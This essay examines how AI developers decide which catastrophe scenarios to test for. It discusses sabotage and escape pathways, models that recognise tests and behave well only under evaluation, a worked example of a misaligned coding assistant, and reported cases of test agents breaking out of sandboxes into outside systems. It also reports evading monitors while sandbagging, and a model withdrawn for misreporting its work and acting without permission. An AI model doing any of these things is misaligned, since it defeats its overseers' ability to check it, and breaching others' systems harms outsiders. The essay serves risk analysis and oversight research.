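OpenAI applies the rule to only some of the dangers it can't exclude. Its framework lists five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it for each major release. Someone must be able to describe how AI would lead to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools. And people must either feel it immediately or have no practical way to put it right.

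Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research meet OpenAI's criteria for dangers to measure at each release. Persuasion does not, and OpenAI deals with it through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. Nuclear weapons are in a second group, which the company studies but does not measure at each release, partly because much of the necessary information is classified.

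In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only dangers that are specific, named and measurable. The requirement that a danger be measurable is the hardest to defend, since not knowing how to test for a danger doesn't make it less likely. But the requirement is practical, because if safeguards applied whenever OpenAI could not rule a danger out, and no test could ever show that a model lacked the dangerous ability, OpenAI would have to apply the strictest safeguards to every model indefinitely.

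A danger that fails the condition must still be handled in some other way, and the framework provides ways to handle several such dangers. For example, if a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, the testers should find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on what it can do.

Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. Attackers with two dangerous models may do more damage than attackers with one, even though the harm might seem the same whatever the company does, as with the power cut in the release review. OpenAI therefore requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

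### Leaving scenarios out by judgement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on written argument about what its models might do. One Anthropic risk report, mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe by its own actions. In four, the model sabotages Anthropic's own work: it does safety research badly on purpose, sabotages particular safety projects, hides weaknesses in code to help future models, or corrupts the data used to train future models. In two more, it escapes and operates independently, or keeps running inside the company without permission. In the last two, it sabotages research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The report gives each a page or two, followed by about a page on "other pathways".

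Anthropic's reports use at least three different grounds for not taking a scenario further:

| What Anthropic sets aside | Ground |
|---|---|
| Harm that people intend and direct, in the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | It is outside the scope of the report |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 itself | The overall risk is "very low but not negligible" |
| Greater risk from a later model, Opus 5 | Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk, and it shows no new worrying tendencies |

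A report can leave a scenario out of scope without judging it improbable. The sabotage report leaves out human misuse, while Anthropic's system cards describe tests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This division is reasonable if somebody checks for scenarios that neither document covers. One might be a dishonest employee who gives a vague instruction to a model that is willing to carry it too far.

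Anthropic's sabotage report describes the risk as "very low but not negligible", which is more candid than Brookhaven's assurances about its collider because it acknowledges that the company has accepted a risk above zero. To judge whether the company should have accepted it, readers also need to know roughly how low "very low" is. The phrase could describe a 1% chance of catastrophe or a one in a million chance.

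The third ground, which appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, saves a lot of work, because if a thorough review found an earlier model safe enough and the new one can do no more, much of the old argument should carry over. This is the same kind of evidence as the previous controller's ten years of service. Its weakness is that it compares the models only "overall". In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5 on some tests, so a reviewer has to ask whether any of those abilities matter to a particular scenario. Any mistake in the review of Fable 5 also carries over to each model that the company compares with it. This ground can't be used for a model like Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes as advancing the frontier.

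Mowshowitz also noticed that the list of scenarios changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8* he writes that Anthropic used six pathways for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and added new ones for Opus 4.8. The report on Opus 4.6 had eight. Some of the changes may come only from merging and splitting entries, but a developer needs to give a reason for removing a scenario as much as for adding one. Mowshowitz is a commentator working from published documents, so his comments don't replace an outside review like the one DeepMind's safety case received.

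### Tests that a model may recognise

Both companies rely heavily on tests, but an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode until they were over. The software had no wish to deceive anyone, and the paper's argument doesn't require an AI model to have wishes either, only to behave as if it were planning.

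They work through the example of an AI coding assistant. The company gives it 1,000 test tasks and, if it never writes insecure code, releases it for 10,000 real ones. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, which here means that it would prefer to write insecure code in real use. What a clean record shows depends on how a misaligned assistant would behave:

| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests | Insecure programs if it is misaligned and released |
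|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code at random, 1% of the time | Less than 1 in 20,000 | About 100 |
| Recognises every test and behaves well until release | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests, and chooses the rate that suits it best | About 27% | About 10 |

In the first row, the tests would almost certainly have exposed a misaligned assistant. In the second, they provide no evidence, however many are run. In the third, the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, so it must misbehave equally often in both. If it misbehaves often, the testers will catch it, and if it misbehaves rarely, it gains little from being released. Its best rate is about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing every test. A pass therefore lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%, but a misaligned assistant also does much less harm at that rate.

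This calculation assumes that the assistant gains nothing from being released and behaving well. If behaving well on a task is worth even a thousandth as much to it as misbehaving on one, the paper's formula implies that it should never misbehave. The tests would then prevent harm as long as the assistant couldn't tell them from real use, but they wouldn't reveal what it would do if nobody were checking, so the company would have no reason to lower its 50% estimate.

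More often, a model might be able to tell only some of the time whether it is being tested. Suppose real tasks often contain something that no test could include, such as a reply from a customer with a long history. A misaligned model could behave perfectly until it saw such a sign, so again adding tests would not help. If instead some tests contain signs that they are tests, the model may take the absence of a sign to mean that it is in real use, and misbehave in the tests that lack one. More tests would then improve the chance of catching it, provided the testers notice the misbehaviour. They may not if the model chooses harms that look like honest mistakes.

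Kovařík and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should disregard such scheming until there is more evidence that it is close. They reply that people might not detect it when it arrived, and that solutions could take a long time to develop. This is a good argument for doing some research, which is all they use it to support, but it would be a weaker argument for stopping a release because it does not depend on how probable scheming is in the model under review. Others expect that companies will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or detect scheming by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues regard both expectations as guesses about future methods, which researchers should settle by trying those methods.

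By 2026 there was evidence for this worry. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.8 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic responded with a trial inside the company and with test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Mowshowitz described this as realising that the ordinary tests were mostly useless and no longer relying on them. The description is harsh, but a company in the second row of the table ought to stop relying on such tests.

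OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that when testers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI points out that Astra was following instructions, and that it otherwise broke fewer rules than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors might therefore have missed it if Astra had hidden its abilities during the real evaluations, though the result doesn't show that it ever did.

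One of OpenAI's tests illustrates how much a clean result can show. The engineers set very hard tasks and left a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation. Astra never did. Like a fault deliberately put into a spare controller, Sol's failures show that the test can catch the behaviour, but not that it would catch a model better at recognising traps.

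Even very good evidence may leave too much doubt. Suppose that everything a developer has learned about a model is encouraging and leaves only a 3% chance that it is scheming, but the developer wants the risk of a catastrophe to be at most 0.25%. If the developer cautiously assumes that a scheming model would always cause a catastrophe, the odds against scheming have to rise from about 32 to 1 to 399 to 1. That requires further evidence that is about 12 times more likely if the model is not scheming than if it is.

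A clean test result would provide this if honest models always passed and scheming ones failed about 92% of the time. If a scheming model recognised the test half the time and then behaved well, a clean result would lower the probability of scheming only from 3% to about 1.5%. The developer might do better to limit what the model can reach and watch it closely, so that a scheming model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

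### What developers assumed about isolation

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities need a secure place to work, usually a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model from reaching the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's account, before July it focused its monitoring on models that its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, because it considered those the riskiest work. It did not monitor every other use of a model with tools. A company has to rank risks this way when monitoring is expensive, but OpenAI was relying on isolation for the work it did not monitor.

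OpenAI's 2025 framework raised a closely related possibility 15 months before the incident. It warned that a model with strong cyber abilities and enough independence might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would make the company less able to track and limit every other risk. The warning was about OpenAI's control of its own models and did not mention an outside company as the victim. A reader could have agreed with it without asking what would happen to other people's systems if a test went wrong.

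The framework also explains why testing is dangerous. To measure everything a model can do, testers use a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had an adequate precaution but didn't use it in the test. Removing one safeguard, even for a good reason, makes the others more important, and in this test the main remaining safeguard was isolation.

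Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also reached real organisations' systems. According to Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, three organisations were affected because people had misconfigured evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says that Meta has revealed similar incidents. None of the eight pathways that Anthropic named for Opus 4.6 covers an ordinary test that affects outsiders because somebody set it up badly. Most of them require a model that is working against its developer, and people thinking about such scenarios can easily overlook ordinary mistakes.

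OpenAI strengthened its isolation measures after July. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the company's network controls, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone, and that the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

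Closing one route out of a sandbox is evidence about that route only. Reviewers who recorded the possibility as "a model may reach outside systems during a test" should therefore keep it open after the first repair. They can lower its probability, but only to the extent that they have reason to think few other routes remain.

### A release that test results stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more likely to be dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It had also become more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

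This decision was easier than those about ChatGPT agent or Astra, because there was evidence for the danger. A model that can recognise tests may pass them while remaining dangerous, but it has little reason to fail an honesty test on purpose. So the possibility that a model recognises tests weakens the case for release much more than the case against it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business and that the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. For the same reason, the cancellation shows little about what OpenAI would do if tests cast doubt on a model that customers would love.

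On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and use an alarm that automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.

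OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" for this work and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. This difficulty is real, but it is also a reason to write down the assumptions, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them a surprising result has overturned. The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, so a doubt about how customers might use the finished model belongs in another document.

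### What European law asks for

European Union rules partly determine which scenarios companies consider. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The definition covers both actual and "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, among other things. Companies can sign a 2025 Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for scenarios for each systemic risk a company identifies, and lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

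The last of these overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. A company can therefore have good reasons for excluding a danger from its own list and still have to assess it under the Code. OpenAI's separate document for its European and Californian duties covers models it has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't specify a probability, and a risk isn't necessarily foreseeable in the legal sense just because somebody has mentioned it. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of TEPCO's executives even though they had seen the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. European courts would apply a different law with a different purpose and could well decide otherwise. But after the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a model reaching external systems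 during a test.

### How long the list should be

Developers have a fair case against considering every scenario anyone can describe. People can invent scenarios much faster than a company can test for them, and experts who spend a month on a far-fetched one have less time to study cyberattacks. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

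Delaying a release can also harm people. If Astra can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers, and attackers have other tools in the meantime, the hospital is less safe for each week its defenders have to wait. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Each additional scenario the company guards against by refusing or pausing tasks is likely to add to these interruptions.

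Competition makes the problem worse. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but a careful developer does little for the world's safety if its customers move to a careless one. This is a better argument for common rules than for setting aside a failure scenario, because the danger to the public is the same whichever developer's model causes it.

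These are good reasons for not investigating a scenario, but they are not evidence that it won't happen. A company that doesn't investigate one can still spend more on precautions that don't depend on guessing the right scenario. Monitoring that can interrupt any unauthorised action and limits on what a model can reach may each stop a failure that no reviewer thought of. The company can pay for both without first agreeing on how likely each scenario on the list is.

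OpenAI's proposal of 30 November takes this approach. The industry would set limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, but OpenAI had already found in September that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.
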